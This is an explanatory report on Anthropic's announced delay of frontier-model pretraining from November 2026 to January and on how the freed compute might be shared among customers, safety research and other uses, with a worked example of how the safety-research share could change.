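On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards slower development. The main purpose of the delay was to give Anthropic time to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights.

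Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports Anthropic's statement that more than 100 technical employees are leaving work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference for projects that include alignment. They will presumably need GPUs for their experiments, but Amodei didn't say, when explaining the delay, what will happen to the compute that pretraining would have used.

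Anthropic could use that compute in several ways. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists serving customers for revenue and doing safety research as the two main options for a lab that slows its training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and might now use the compute for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic could also rent fewer GPUs. It was returning chips at about that time, which may be a sign of this or may be unrelated.

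Even a plan meant to slow AI development may give most of the freed compute to customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the lab cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute. Customers' share rises by 32 percentage points, while misuse classifiers and research that doesn't improve capabilities gain 7 points each. That research, which is the kind safety teams do, would still have almost three times as much compute as before, because it started with so little.

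A small part of the compute freed by Anthropic's delay to pretraining could make a similar difference. If pretraining would have used 10 per cent of the company's compute and safety researchers got a fifth of that, their share of the total would rise from about 4 to 6 per cent during the delay. Anthropic could show whether anything like this happened by repeating its July measurement before pretraining starts in January.
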